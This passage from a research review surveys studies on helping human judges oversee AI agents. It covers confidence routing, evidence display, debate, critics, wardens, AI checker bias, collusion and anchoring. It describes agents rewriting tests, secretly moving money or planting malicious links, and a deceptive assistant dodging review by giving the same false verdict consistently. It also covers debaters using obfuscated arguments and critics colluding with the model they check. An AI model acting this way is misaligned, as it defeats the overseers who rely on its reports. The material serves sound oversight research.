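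Showing verdicts is sometimes better for average accuracy than hiding them. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026) tested an assistant that made recommendations to people reviewing court judgments against defendants who had not responded to a lawsuit. Reviewers followed some wrong recommendations but caught most of them, and the correct recommendations improved their accuracy more than the wrong ones reduced it. That assistant was more accurate than unaided reviewers on every legal requirement they checked. The DeepMind assistant was less accurate than people on the 280 doubtful sentences, so showing its verdicts was less likely to help. The best display therefore depends partly on which cases reach the judge.

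### What changed with practice

The team next repeated the evidence-only version with 264 people to collect enough ratings for majority verdicts. The majority verdict was correct for 84.5 per cent of the 280 sentences. Combining these verdicts with the AI's verdicts on the other sentences gave an overall accuracy of 91.3 per cent, compared with 89.3 per cent when the people were unaided.

This comparison probably overstates the value of the evidence. The unaided ratings came from the first wave, while the 264 people included some who had taken part in earlier experiments and had got better at the task. A later wave compared practised people with and without help during the same period:

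| Help for practised people | Individual accuracy on the 280 sentences | Accuracy of the whole system, using majority verdicts |
|---|---|---|
| None | 74.1% | 90.3% |
| Search results and quotations | No significant difference | 90.5% |
| The same, with reasoning and verdicts | No significant difference | 89.3% |
| Full output, including confidence | 70.0% | 88.9% |

Evidence added only 0.2 points to the system's accuracy here, which could easily be due to chance. Practised people without help did about as well on the doubtful sentences as people with evidence had done in the previous wave (75.1 per cent). The two waves' majority verdicts are not directly comparable, because the later wave had fewer ratings per sentence, but much of the two-point gain could have come from practice.

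Seeing the full output, including confidence, made practised people significantly worse at judging. More of their own judgments were already correct, so wrong advice could do more harm, and an assistant that was right on 60.5 per cent of these sentences could do little to help them. They could also search the web themselves, so they may already have been finding the evidence the assistant would have shown them.

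Skilled people sometimes judge well when they see the assistant's full output. In *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026), experts at answering questions could see an AI's answer, confidence and explanation before deciding whether to switch to the AI's answer. The AI misled them on 1.7 per cent of opportunities, and they missed 3.9 per cent of their chances to benefit from it.

A safety team's judges would work on agent logs for weeks, so they would soon resemble the practised group. A display that helped them in their first week could be useless or harmful by their tenth. The team would have to keep testing it against unaided judges with equal experience, because comparing new results with an old baseline would mix up the effects of the display and of practice.

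### Other tasks, including deception

Routing has worked less well outside fact-checking. Xu and colleagues assembled 1,886 questions on general knowledge, reasoning, long documents and deception, and collected answers from 420 people. They left out one set on which GPT-5-mini was nearly perfect, and tested routing on 952 of the remaining questions. Routing raised accuracy from 68.9 per cent for the AI alone to 69.3 per cent. Only the person was right on 85 of the questions. A perfect router would have chosen the person's answer on all 85 and reached 77.8 per cent, but the system sent only nine of them to people because the AI's confidence was too high on the rest.

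On the deception questions, the AI's confidence did not help to distinguish its right answers from its wrong ones. In a randomly chosen pair of one right and one wrong answer, the right one had the higher confidence score about 50 per cent of the time, the same as chance, and none of the 39 ways of calculating confidence did noticeably better. These questions are the closest in the study to judging acceptability, and people had a lot to contribute to them. On SHADE-Arena, the sabotage test, perfect routing would have raised accuracy from 57.8 to 79.7 per cent, but routing by confidence did not raise it.

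Shi and colleagues later tried 260 combinations of datasets, confidence measures and human–AI pairings on safety-relevant questions. Even when they picked the best routing rule for each combination after seeing the results, accuracy averaged 0.3 points below the better of the person and the AI alone. Help can also interfere with routing. People who used the assistant that split questions into parts became more confident, so a rule that chose between the person and the AI based on confidence picked the person's answers more often, but the combined system was no more accurate.

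Xu and colleagues also tested two kinds of help on questions where GPT-5-mini had low confidence. The first showed people its two most likely answers with short explanations. Individual accuracy rose from 28.4 to 38.3 per cent, about the same as the AI's 37.7 per cent, but most of the gain came from questions that the AI had got right:

| | No help | The AI's top two answers |
|---|---|---|
| Questions the AI got right | 43.5% | 60.9% |
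| Questions the AI got wrong | 19.3% | 24.6% |

The second row's increase could be due to chance. Xu and colleagues describe the pattern as overreliance, and report that people adopted one of the AI's suggestions 61 per cent of the time even when the AI was wrong. But people's accuracy on those questions did not fall, so the table doesn't show that the help made them abandon right answers overall, only that it did little to correct the AI's mistakes.

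Offering a second answer helps only if people choose it when the AI's top answer is wrong. People seldom did this when Shi and colleagues showed them up to three answers in random order. On one deception test, when the AI's top answer was wrong but another listed answer was right, only 11 per cent of those who picked from the list chose the right one.

The second kind of help split each question into parts. People answered the parts on which GPT-5-mini was unsure, and the model combined everything into a final answer. This helped with questions that required looking up several facts, but it failed on deception. On the 17 low-confidence deception questions in the test set, the majority answer was right on nine among unaided people and on 13 among those who saw the top two answers, while splitting the questions produced no right answers.

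The problem was how GPT-5-mini divided the questions. In one transcript, an AI tutor secretly tried to get a user to click a malicious link during a conversation about gardening. The model produced 10 subtasks about weeds, plants and keeping cats away, but none about whether the tutor was behaving suspiciously. In another, an agent secretly moved money to an unauthorised account, and the model produced 14 subtasks about spreadsheet columns and payment checks. It answered all 14 itself with high confidence, so people had nothing to do.

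A judge who is given a list of subtasks can miss bad behaviour even if they answer every one correctly. If the assistant divided the review of a coding agent's work into "Does the program run?" and "Do the tests pass?", the judge could answer both correctly and never consider whether the agent had rewritten the tests. People who know the standard should write the questions, and each judge should see the whole case before giving a verdict.

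### Do judges read the evidence?

Evidence-only assistance depends on judges looking at the evidence. In *Show me the evidence*, Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026) asked 208 people to decide whether to use an AI's verdict on a factual claim or do more research. Everyone saw the verdict and a confidence score, and could click to open two source documents. Some also saw an explanation of the verdict or of the AI's uncertainty.

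Without an explanation, 83 per cent of people opened every document, compared with 55 to 57 per cent of those who had one. People used the AI's verdict 73 per cent of the time when it was right and 36 per cent when it was wrong, and explanations made no significant difference to how often they used it. Because the verdict was always visible, the experiment can't show how evidence alone affects people. But it suggests that people can rely on an explanation instead of reading the sources, which is a reason to leave it out if the judge's own reading is meant to be the safeguard.

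Warren and colleagues had also hidden where the documents came from, and some people took statistics as a sign that a source was reliable. A judge might likewise be too impressed by a quoted line such as "212 of 212 tests passed".

### If the assistant is trying to mislead

The assistants in these experiments made mistakes, but nobody had set them up to mislead the judges. An assistant that was biased towards accepting bad behaviour could undermine the routing and the evidence.

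Routing, which decides whether a human reviews a verdict, is the easier target for manipulation. With 50 usable outputs and a threshold of 62 per cent, no human reviews a verdict if 32 of the outputs agree on it. Measuring agreement is safer than asking a model how sure it is, since the model can misreport its confidence. But a deceptive model could still avoid review by consistently giving the same false verdict.

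A developer could limit the damage by also sending judges a random sample of the confident cases. In the DeepMind data, a tenth of the confident verdicts would contain about 12 of the 125 confident errors. Judges would still have to recognise the errors, preferably without seeing the assistant's output. The developer could also route cases by facts the assistant doesn't control, such as whether separate software found a changed test file.

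Software can also check that quotations are genuine. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024) describes a system that marked quotations as verified or unverified for AI judges. The judges initially gave both kinds equal weight, but gave unverified quotations less weight after clearer instructions. Checking quotations discourages invented evidence but not one-sided selection of genuine quotations, which can mislead even a judge who reasons perfectly.

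Preferring hard evidence may not protect judges either. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (2026), people judged debates about mystery stories. In one story, 29 of the 34 judges who relied on physical evidence were right, compared with four of the 16 who did not. In another, judges who relied on such evidence did no better than the rest. No type of reasoning protected judges from the biases the study examined.

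The DeepMind result therefore can't settle whether evidence-only assistance is safe with a hostile assistant. To find out, a team could plant bad behaviour in agent logs and give every judge the full log with a search tool, then randomly assign the judges to different kinds of help:

| Help in addition to the log | What the comparison would show |
|---|---|
| None | How many bad behaviours judges accept alone |
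| Genuine quotations from an assistant told to be helpful | Whether ordinary evidence-only help is worth having |
| Genuine quotations from an assistant told to get everything accepted | How much harm one-sided selection can do |
| The same hostile quotations, plus results from a fixed list of software checks | Whether the checks undo that harm |

Evidence-only assistance would pass only if judges with hostile quotations accepted no more bad behaviour than judges with only the log. A small study that found "no significant difference" would not establish this. If judges with only the log accepted 30 per cent of the bad behaviours and hostile quotations did no harm, the team would still need about 1,300 independent verdicts on bad behaviour in each group to have an 80 per cent chance of ruling out a rise of five percentage points.

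The hostile assistant should also be good at misleading judges, which the team could achieve by letting it practise on real judges and telling it which checks they usually make. The team should report the results separately for each type of bad behaviour. The judges should be experienced, because the benefit of seeing evidence disappeared with practice in the DeepMind experiments, but the harm from a hostile selection of evidence might not. If experienced judges gained nothing from helpful quotations and lost accuracy with hostile ones, the team would do better to give them the log and a search tool without the assistant.

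## Does a second AI voice protect the judge?

A judge who works without an assistant avoids its bias but has to search a long log alone. Another option is a second AI that has a reason to expose what the first one gets wrong or leaves out. In a debate, two AIs argue to the judge for opposing answers. Researchers usually compare debate with consultancy, in which a single AI argues for one answer and the judge can ask it questions.

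Suppose an assistant defends the coding agent by saying it fixed the bug and all 212 tests pass. In a consultancy, the judge has to think to ask how the agent got the last two tests to pass. In a debate, an opponent that has read the log can reply that the agent changed the expected results at step 340. The opponent has already done the slow search through the log, so the judge only has to look at one step.

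Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei, who proposed debate in 2018, also meant it as a way to train AI systems. Each debater earns a reward for convincing the judge. If a lie is easier to expose than to defend, honesty is the best way to win, even for a debater trained only to win. This works only if the opponent can find the flaw in a dishonest argument and the judge can recognise it once it is pointed out.

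### Debates about hidden texts

The first tests with human judges found no benefit. In *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions* (2022), Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues had people who knew a long text write a convincing case for a right answer and another for a wrong one. Seeing both cases did not help judges who had not read the full text to choose correctly. The team added a round of counter-arguments in *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (2022), but judges still did about as well without the arguments as with them.

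Debate worked better in a later study, *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023). Julian Michael and colleagues gave debaters a story that the judge could not see, and judges were more accurate after debates than after consultancies. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) attributes many of the errors in consultancies to the consultant obscuring the relevant evidence. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues note in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) that the benefit appeared with skilled human debaters but not with GPT-4. In one human debate, the debater with the correct answer lied about the story. The opponent exposed the lie and won, so the debate punished dishonesty as intended but left the judge with the wrong answer.

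*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, by Akbir Khan and colleagues (2024), used AI debaters and also found that judges were more accurate with debate than with consultancy. Making the debaters more persuasive improved judges' accuracy, but making consultants more persuasive reduced it, because judges agreed with them more often whether or not they were right.

In these experiments, the debaters could quote a text that the judge could not otherwise see. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) point out in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* that the advantage of debate shrinks when the judge can see the text too. Part of the benefit therefore probably came from the quotations. A judge of AI behaviour is between these two cases, with a log that is available but too long to read in full.

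### Why the consultant is easy to beat

In most of these comparisons, the researchers told the consultant to argue for the wrong answer half the time, so a judge who always copied the consultant would be right only half the time. This gives the researchers enough wrong cases to study, but it makes consultancy look worse than it would with an assistant that is usually right.

The effect is visible in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), in which Rahman, Issaka and colleagues asked 68 people to judge claims about COVID-19. Half of the judges held mainstream views about the disease and half were sceptical of them. Each recorded a first verdict and then took part in three rounds with either one AI consultant or two AI debaters, all based on GPT-4o and supplied with reference sources. Combining the paper's subgroups gives these results:

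| | Judges' accuracy before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Consultant argued for the right answer | 62% | 84% |
| Consultant argued for the wrong answer | 61% | 37% |
| All consultancies | 61% | 60% |
| Debates | 63% | 70% |

Debate beat consultancy by ten points. But if a consultant were right in a share *p* of cases, and judges responded to it in the same way, their accuracy would be

84*p* + 37(1 − *p*)

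Judges score 70 per cent when the consultant is right about 70 per cent of the time. If the consultant were right 90 per cent of the time, judges would score 79 per cent and debate would look worse.

That higher average would not make consultancy safer, because judges would still be right in only 37 per cent of the cases where the consultant was wrong. When a consultant argued against a judge's correct first verdict, the judge gave it up 51 per cent of the time, which is overreliance in the strict sense.

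The results varied with the judges' prior beliefs. Mainstream judges were right 71 per cent of the time after a debate and 56 per cent after a consultancy. For sceptical judges, the figures were 69 and 64 per cent, a difference that could be due to chance. When the consultant argued against a right answer, sceptics kept it 61 per cent of the time, compared with 40 per cent for mainstream judges. Rahman and colleagues had most participants judge several claims, so the results of the 896 sessions come from fewer than 896 people.

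### When the model chooses its own answer

Open consultancy, in which the model argues for the answer it would give anyway, is a harder comparison. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026) used it in *Confirmation Bias*. They knew of no published test in which human judges did better with another method than with a leading model acting as an open consultant.

In the first experiment, 192 people questioned GPT-3.5 about law, surgery and Lojban, an invented language. Each person had four two-choice questions, and the model's direct answer was right on three of them. People were right 55 per cent of the time before the conversation and 71 per cent afterwards. They would have done better by copying the model's direct answers, which were right 75 per cent of the time.

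Half of these people first read arguments that the model had written for both answers. They scored 73 per cent and the others scored 69 per cent, but the arguments had no significant effect on accuracy overall. The longer preprint, *Confirmation bias* (2025), adds that people who had read both arguments were more accurate where the model's answer was wrong. The researchers had not planned this analysis, but Si and colleagues found the same pattern with two-sided arguments in fact-checking. Reading both arguments also made the probabilities people gave for their final answers less accurate.

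People were right on 72 of the 192 questions the model had got wrong. In 20 of those 72, the model supported the right answer during the conversation. In another 40, people drew contradictions out of the model, worked out the answer from what it told them, or did both. Questioning an assistant can therefore expose errors, but here it did so in a minority of the cases where the model was wrong.

The second experiment gave people more time and independent sources. Over several weeks, 106 freelancers answered 48 questions on the same subjects. For each one, they saw GPT-4's answer, which was right 75 per cent of the time, and then spent about 20 minutes researching the question online. Half also received a list of questions from GPT-4 to guide their research. Those with the list were right 73 per cent of the time, and those without it 74 per cent. Experts thought that only 39 per cent of the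 suggested questions were likely to lead a layperson towards the right answer.

Researching GPT-4's answers made people more confident in them, including the wrong ones. Some increase would be reasonable, because an answer is somewhat more likely to be right if a search finds nothing against it. But when an answer is wrong, some searches should uncover the error, and for a well-calibrated researcher those cases would outweigh the others, so average confidence in wrong answers should fall. The increase suggests that people gave too much weight to supporting details, or to their own failure to find a contradiction. One participant wrote that nothing "specifically disputed" the AI's answer, and concluded that it must be correct. These were difficult specialist subjects, and an expert judge might know better where to look.

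Recchia and colleagues also reanalysed transcripts from a 2022 study by Samuel Bowman and colleagues. There, people talking to a language model outperformed both the model alone and people alone, which seemed to show that even simple conversation could support oversight. But on factual questions, people who ended with the right answer had sent the model an average of 4.5 messages, compared with 5.6 for those who ended with a wrong one, and people were most accurate when they sent none.

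This could be explained by people answering the questions they know and copying the model on the rest. Suppose a person knows the answers to 30 of 100 questions, and the model is right on 70, including 20 of those 30. The person answers 30 correctly and copies 50 right answers from the model, for a total of 80. That is more than either would get alone, even though the person never examined an argument. If a better model also got the ten questions that only the person had known, the person would add nothing. The evidence for this habit is indirect, since harder questions would also lead to longer conversations. On questions about long stories, which people had no time to read, the number of messages was not significantly related to accuracy.

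### Debates in 2026

Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, tested 507 people on obscure scientific topics, such as the risks of "mirror life". They arranged for about half the judges to start with a false belief about the general topic. Claude Opus 4.5 played both debaters, and each debater had three turns of up to 100 words.

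People chose the right one of two statements 41.3 per cent of the time before a debate and 57.6 per cent afterwards. With a single consultant, accuracy went from 51.3 to 48.8 per cent, even though people became more confident. The gain from debate was statistically significant, but the debate group started ten points behind the consultancy group and finished only nine points ahead. With about 100 people per experiment, that final gap is weak evidence that debate is better. In the DeepMind fact-checking experiment, showing people two opposing outputs did not help.

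Combining people's verdicts worked well. When Carro and colleagues grouped judges and weighted their votes by confidence, the groups' accuracy rose from 45.8 per cent before the debate to 65.3 per cent after it. Letting people discuss a debate they had all read added nothing. A safety team with several judges could therefore try collecting their verdicts separately and counting them before anyone discusses the case.

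The debaters in that study had no instructions to exploit people's weaknesses. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, 369 people each read an AI-written debate about which of two suspects was guilty in a detective story. In most of the debates, the researchers had kept the evidence the same but rewritten one side's speeches to use a trick: extra length, impressive jargon, logical fallacies or an emphasis on information introduced early. The tricks moved verdicts towards the rewritten side by an average of 8.6 percentage points, whether that side was right or wrong, even though the opponent had a chance to respond.

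However, the opponents' speeches did not change, so nobody pointed out the tricks. The researchers had also kept only rewrites that swayed at least one AI judge, so tricks in ordinary debates may be weaker. But only 30 per cent of people could say afterwards which side had used a trick. They chose that side 48 per cent of the time, compared with 63 per cent for everyone else.

Judges were also right more often when the correct side spoke first (63 per cent versus 41 per cent). But there were only four stories, and the same side always spoke first in a given story, so differences between the stories could explain the gap.

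### Flaws that nobody can find

Even an unbiased judge can't use an objection that the opponent can't make. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025) defines an obfuscated argument as one with a flaw that neither debater can find with a feasible amount of computation. It credits the idea to Barnes and Christiano (2020).

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025) illustrates the problem using factoring, which means finding the smaller numbers that divide a large one. Suppose a debater claims that a number with several hundred digits has no factors except 1 and itself. The debater splits the possible factors into 1,000 groups and claims separately that each one contains no factor. The opponent disputes one of these claims, the debater splits that group again, and so on until the judge has a single division to check.

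A quick mathematical test can show that the number does have factors. Both debaters then know that at least one of the 1,000 claims is false. To identify a false one, the opponent would have to find a factor, and for some numbers of this size no known method on ordinary computers could do that in a reasonable time. The opponent therefore has to guess which group contains a factor, will probably guess wrong, and then loses. The judge could run the quick test too in this case, but other questions may have no such shortcut.

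An assistant could defend a large change to a program in the same way, by claiming separately that each of 1,000 small edits is harmless. The opponent might have good reason to think the whole change is unsafe without being able to identify the edit responsible. If the judge dismisses objections that don't point to a specific flaw, the assistant wins with a false argument, but if the judge accepts them, an opponent can defeat any long argument, including an honest one.

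Prover-estimator debate changes the opponent's task to avoid this problem. One AI, the prover, breaks its argument into smaller claims, and the other, the estimator, gives the probability that each claim is true. An estimator that expects one of 1,000 claims to be false, but can't tell which, can give each a probability of 99.9 per cent and so warn the judge that the whole argument may fail. If the prover can't tell which claim is false either, it can't show that these estimates are wrong. This protection is derived from a mathematical model of the debaters, so it would still have to be tested with real ones.

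Dishonest debaters also have simpler options. *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* (2019) points out that some misleading arguments sound plausible but need a long rebuttal. A debater can keep making them until the judge runs out of patience and goes with a first impression. Some true answers also take many facts to prove, and a dishonest opponent only has to avoid revealing them. "The agent behaved acceptably" is often such an answer, so an honest defender might need far more of the judge's time than a dishonest accuser.

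### Critics

A full debate may be unnecessary. Elasky and colleagues tested a simpler arrangement in which one AI proposes an answer, a second agrees or disagrees and explains why, and a weaker AI decides whether to accept the answer. The tasks were programming and logic puzzles with known solutions. In three of the five combinations of models, adding the second AI cut the judge's rate of accepting wrong answers by 7 to 10 percentage points without making the judge reject many more right ones. Further rounds of rebuttal brought no measurable improvement.

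In the other two combinations, the critic was no better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones. It also seemed to discourage checking. The share of cases in which the judge verified the answer fell by tens of percentage points after a critique, because the judge summarised the critic's opinion instead of testing it. Five combinations are too few to establish a general rule, and none of the judges was human. But in the flight-simulator experiments, people likewise checked their gauges less when an automated aid was also monitoring them.

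Critics can also invent errors. OpenAI's CriticGPT, which the company presented in 2024, was a model trained to point out bugs in code. Critiques from such models help people find flaws, but some of the flaws they report don't exist. Developers can make a critic more willing to speak up, and it will then usually find more real errors and invent more false ones. Suppose two settings of a critic review 1,000 pieces of work, 50 of them flawed:

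| | Cautious setting | Aggressive setting |
|---|---|---|
| Flawed pieces reported | 30 of 50 | 45 of 50 |
| Sound pieces reported | 48 of 950 | 190 of 950 |
| Chance that a report is correct | 38% | 19% |

The aggressive setting finds 15 more flawed pieces, but the judge has to check 157 more reports, or about ten for each extra flawed piece. That extra checking is probably justified for behaviour that could do serious damage, but not if the judge gets used to false alarms and stops checking, or believes the reports and rejects sound work.

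Training a critic to win makes it more likely to invent errors, but a critic can still help the judge. Kenton and colleagues trained an AI to solve mathematics problems and, in a separate role, to criticise the solutions, with a weaker AI as the judge. The solver's accuracy peaked at 74.7 per cent with a critic, compared with 72.6 per cent without one. More importantly, the judge stayed reliable for much longer with a critic. Without one, the solver learned to fool the judge during training, and the solver's accuracy then declined.

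This only worked because the researchers limited the length of the critiques. In early runs without a limit, the critic wrote longer and longer critiques and won on almost every problem, because length swayed the judge. A limit of up to 150 words prevented this but left the critic less room to explain subtle errors. Kenton and colleagues describe a similar experiment by Wells and colleagues in which the critic learned to exploit the judge with spurious objections.

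### Wardens

Other second AIs watch for manipulation and leave the question itself to the judge. *LLM Wardens* (Wachowiak, Blain and colleagues, 2026) tested a "warden" that read a person's conversation with an AI and could send the person private advice after each message, but couldn't block anything. The 120 participants each made four decisions: which candidate to hire, which files a coding agent could access, which fund to invest in, and which strategy to present to a company's board. In two of the four, the AI they were talking to had a hidden goal, such as getting them to hire the weaker candidate. In the other two, it was just trying to help.

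| | Without a warden | With a warden |
|---|---|---|
| Decisions that matched the manipulative AI's hidden goal | 65.4% | 30.4% |

The warden ran on an older, weaker model than the AI it watched. In simulations where other AIs played the people, manipulators succeeded 34.7 per cent of the time with no warden, 13.5 per cent with a weak one and 10.8 per cent with one as capable as the manipulator. The weak warden's result is encouraging for safety work, where developers may trust an old model but not a new one.

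The warden also interfered with honest advice. People talking to a helpful AI made the appropriate decision 8.6 percentage points less often when they had a warden. In the hiring task, the warden tended to mistake ordinary discussion of two candidates' strengths for an attempt to steer the person. It also gave the least protection from a real manipulator in this task, a reduction of 19 points that could be due to chance.

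Whether a warden is worth having depends on how common manipulation is. If falling for a manipulator and rejecting honest advice are equally harmful, the figures imply that a warden helps overall when more than about 20 per cent of conversations are manipulative. If falling for a manipulator is 19 times as harmful, that threshold drops to about 1.3 per cent.

Some people would have chosen what the manipulator wanted without any persuasion, so the 65.4 per cent figure overstates the manipulator's influence, though the 35-point drop doesn't depend on this. Wachowiak and colleagues also can't tell whether people responded to the content of the warnings or simply to being warned. If any warning would have had the same effect, a faulty or hostile warden could turn judges against good advice just as easily.

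When people judge AI behaviour, a warden would also need access to the log. If it read only the conversation, it might detect flattery or pressure, but it could not detect that the assistant had left out step 340.

### AI checkers have biases of their own

An AI that checks another AI's work may respond to how that work is presented. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) asked five AI models to accept or reject restaurant recommendations. Each recommendation either met all of a customer's criteria or broke exactly one, and when it broke one, the models always saw a review that revealed the problem. The researchers varied the account of how the first AI had supposedly reached its answer, from no account to a detailed walkthrough that claimed to have verified every criterion. They also varied whether each review was labeled with the name of its restaurant.

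The checkers caught at least 99 per cent of the bad recommendations at every level of detail, so an impressive account did not make them too trusting. But three of the five models rejected more of the good recommendations as the account grew longer. When the reviews had no labels, the five models together rejected 39 per cent of good recommendations with no account and 60 per cent with the most detailed one. One Qwen model went from rejecting 58 per cent to rejecting 96 per cent, and was about as confident when it wrongly rejected work as when it correctly accepted it. Two Claude models changed much less.

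In signal-detection terms, the checkers became stricter without becoming better or worse at telling good work from bad. When the reviews had no labels, the checkers explained about 60 per cent of their wrongful rejections by saying they could not tell which restaurant a review described. Labels removed that complaint and reduced the rejections, but the three susceptible models still became stricter as the accounts got longer. They often counted a criterion as failed when no review had confirmed that the restaurant met it.

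A checker that rejects 60 per cent of good work gives the judge little useful information, and training on its verdicts would penalise a target model for describing its work in detail. The experiment also can't show that AI checkers resist deception, because the evidence of every error was in plain view. A long account might be better at hiding errors that are harder to find.

A safety team should therefore test a checker on both acceptable and unacceptable behaviour before relying on it. The team should also vary the length and confidence of the agent's own report while keeping the facts the same. If the checker's verdicts change, the team could remove the report before the checker sees the log.

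### Shared errors and collusion

A second AI adds most when it makes different mistakes from the first. Suppose each of two AIs misses 10 per cent of bad behaviour. If their misses are independent, only 1 per cent of bad behaviour will be missed by both. If half of each one's misses come from a blind spot they share, that figure rises to a little over 5 per cent. If all their misses come from shared blind spots, the second AI catches nothing that the first missed.

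Copies of one model are probably near the bad end of this range. Carro and colleagues had panels of AI judges read a debate, discuss it and then give verdicts. On seven-member panels of Claude Sonnet 4 copies, judges in the minority gave up a right answer 16.5 per cent of the time and corrected a wrong one only 8.6 per cent of the time. On panels that mixed several companies' models, the figures were 11.1 and 27.8 per cent. Discussion raised the mixed panels' accuracy from 58.3 to 64.3 per cent and did not help the other panels. The mixed panels also had instructions to play people of different backgrounds, so the variety of models may not fully explain the difference.

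Models from different companies can still share blind spots, because their developers use similar training methods and much of the same text. They might all miss a form of cheating that appears in none of their training data.

Collusion is a different problem: the second AI could expose the first but doesn't. A critic that favoured the target model's goals might object to the program's formatting without mentioning the rewritten tests. The judge would see a disagreement and conclude that the critic had examined the case properly. Two copies of a deceptive model could do this without communicating, since each could predict what the other would do.

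Rewarding debaters for beating each other discourages collusion, because a debater that stays silent about a flaw gives up an easy win. But that protection comes from training. A model that had learned to pursue some other goal might accept a loss to get the bad behaviour approved, particularly if it could tell that the case was real and its reward no longer depended on the result.

Developers can make both problems less likely by choosing a critic from a different model family, or an older model that they trust. They can also test for them with planted cases. If the critic reports rewritten tests in another model's logs but not the same edits in its own copies' logs, it is either colluding or has a blind spot for work like its own. Either way, the judge shouldn't treat the critic's silence as evidence that the behaviour was acceptable.

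## Does judging before seeing the AI's answer keep the verdict independent?

A second AI can expose some of the assistant's errors, but the judge still reads an AI's answer before forming a view. The order matters because people tend to stay close to the first figure or answer they see, which is called anchoring. *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (2026) describes the classic demonstration. Tversky and Kahneman spun a wheel of fortune and then asked people what percentage of African countries were in the United Nations. People estimated 25 per cent if the wheel had stopped at 10, and 45 per cent if it had stopped at 65.

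An assistant's verdict contains information, so a judge has some reason to move towards it. But a judge who sees the verdict "acceptable" first may read the log looking for reasons to agree. In a commit-first design, the judge records a verdict before seeing the assistant's.

### Making people think first

Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested three "cognitive forcing" designs, which interrupt the habit of accepting advice without thinking. They analysed the answers of 199 online workers who chose the ingredient with the most carbohydrates in pictured meals and picked a replacement with fewer carbohydrates and a similar flavour. A simulated AI identified the right ingredient 75 per cent of the time.

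The researchers compared several forcing designs with no AI and with showing the AI's suggestion and an explanation immediately. In one forcing design, people decided first, then saw the suggestion and could revise their answer. In another, they waited 30 seconds for the suggestion. In a third, they saw it only if they clicked a button.

| Choosing the ingredient to remove | No AI | Suggestion shown immediately | Forcing designs |
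|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, all meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Correct where the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI where it was wrong | | 64% | 48% |

When the AI was wrong, seeing its suggestion immediately made people less accurate, and the forcing designs recovered a little under half of that loss. They did not raise overall accuracy. On the full decision, which included the replacement, people followed wrong advice 26 per cent of the time with forcing and 30 per cent without it, a difference that could be due to chance. The figures pool the three designs, which did not differ significantly, so the experiment can't show that deciding first works better than waiting half a minute.

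People rated the forcing designs as more complex. They also trusted the AI slightly less and were slightly less keen to use the system, though these differences weren't significant. When the AI was wrong, people did best with the designs they liked and trusted least. If a safety team let judges choose their own display, the judges might choose one that protected them poorly from the AI's errors.

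The benefit was also uneven. Buçinca and colleagues divided people by "need for cognition", a measure of how much someone enjoys effortful thinking. When the AI was wrong, forcing raised accuracy on the full decision from 2 to 11 per cent among high scorers and from 3 to 6 per cent among the others, though the smaller rise could be due to chance. Both groups improved by similar amounts on the easier task of choosing the ingredient.

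Forcing designs do not always work. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites an experiment with 373 people in which three such designs failed to reduce the influence of biased AI recommendations on decisions about psychiatric patients' risk of violence. The failure was clearest among people with a low need for cognition.

### Does the first verdict survive?

Judging first keeps a verdict independent only if that verdict still counts after the assistant's answer appears. In *Who Goes First?*, Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues (2022) studied this with 19 veterinary radiologists, who looked for 33 possible findings in each of 40 X-rays of dogs. The AI was an image classifier, not a language model, and it flagged a finding when its confidence reached 60 per cent. Eleven radiologists saw its output from the start, while the other eight recorded their own diagnoses before seeing it.

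The eight radiologists who diagnosed first changed only 70 of 10,560 diagnoses after seeing the AI's output. Those changes were about 5 per cent of the cases in which they had disagreed with it. They also agreed with the AI less overall than radiologists who saw its flags immediately. When the AI flagged a finding, they reported it 65 per cent of the time, compared with 71 per cent for the other group.

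Radiologists who committed to a verdict first tended to keep it, whether or not it was right. On findings where experts usually agree, they were more accurate than the other group when the AI was wrong (66 per cent compared with 62) and less accurate when it was right (94 compared with 96). Both the differences and the groups were small. The AI alone was more accurate than either group, so keeping the first verdict brought no overall gain.

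A language model may be harder to resist when it explains its answers. In *From Tool to Teammate*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2025) gave 70 US doctors written cases to diagnose with a customised version of GPT-4. In one group, doctors answered first and pasted their answers into the system, which produced its own analysis, compared it with theirs and criticised both. The doctors then kept or revised their answers.

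After this exchange, doctors revised many of their first answers, mostly for the better. Their scores for the final diagnosis and next steps rose in 52 cases, fell in 12 and stayed the same in 83, and their overall score rose from 75 to 82 per cent. Doctors who used the AI from the start scored 85 per cent overall, not significantly different from 82, but did about nine points better on the final diagnosis and next steps. The AI alone scored at least as well as the doctors who used it, and the researchers planted no errors in its advice, so the trial can't show how well a first answer protects against bad AI advice.

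The doctors' answers also influenced the AI, even though Everett and colleagues had told it to analyse each case independently before considering those answers. In a sample of 58 cases, all three of a doctor's initial diagnoses appeared in the AI's list 48 per cent of the time when it had been given them, and 3 per cent of the time when it had not. A judge may therefore mistake the AI's repetition of their own view for independent confirmation.

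Telling the AI to ignore the human's first verdict is unlikely to work reliably. In *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems*, neither a warning nor step-by-step reasoning reduced the effect of earlier scores on the AI judge tested. It would be safer to run the assistant without access to the human's verdict and save its output before the human sees it.

There is little other evidence on commit-first designs with language models. *Who Does What?* (2026) cites a study of false statements by language models as evidence that forcing can sometimes worsen automation bias. The study's designs included making people read first. *AI Watchdog*, which concerns manipulative chatbots, reports no known test of cognitive forcing as a defence against manipulation in longer conversations. It is therefore untested whether committing to a verdict first protects a judge who then discusses the case with a persuasive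 assistant.

### What independence buys

Suppose three judges are each right 80 per cent of the time and make their errors independently. The majority is right if all three are right or exactly two are:

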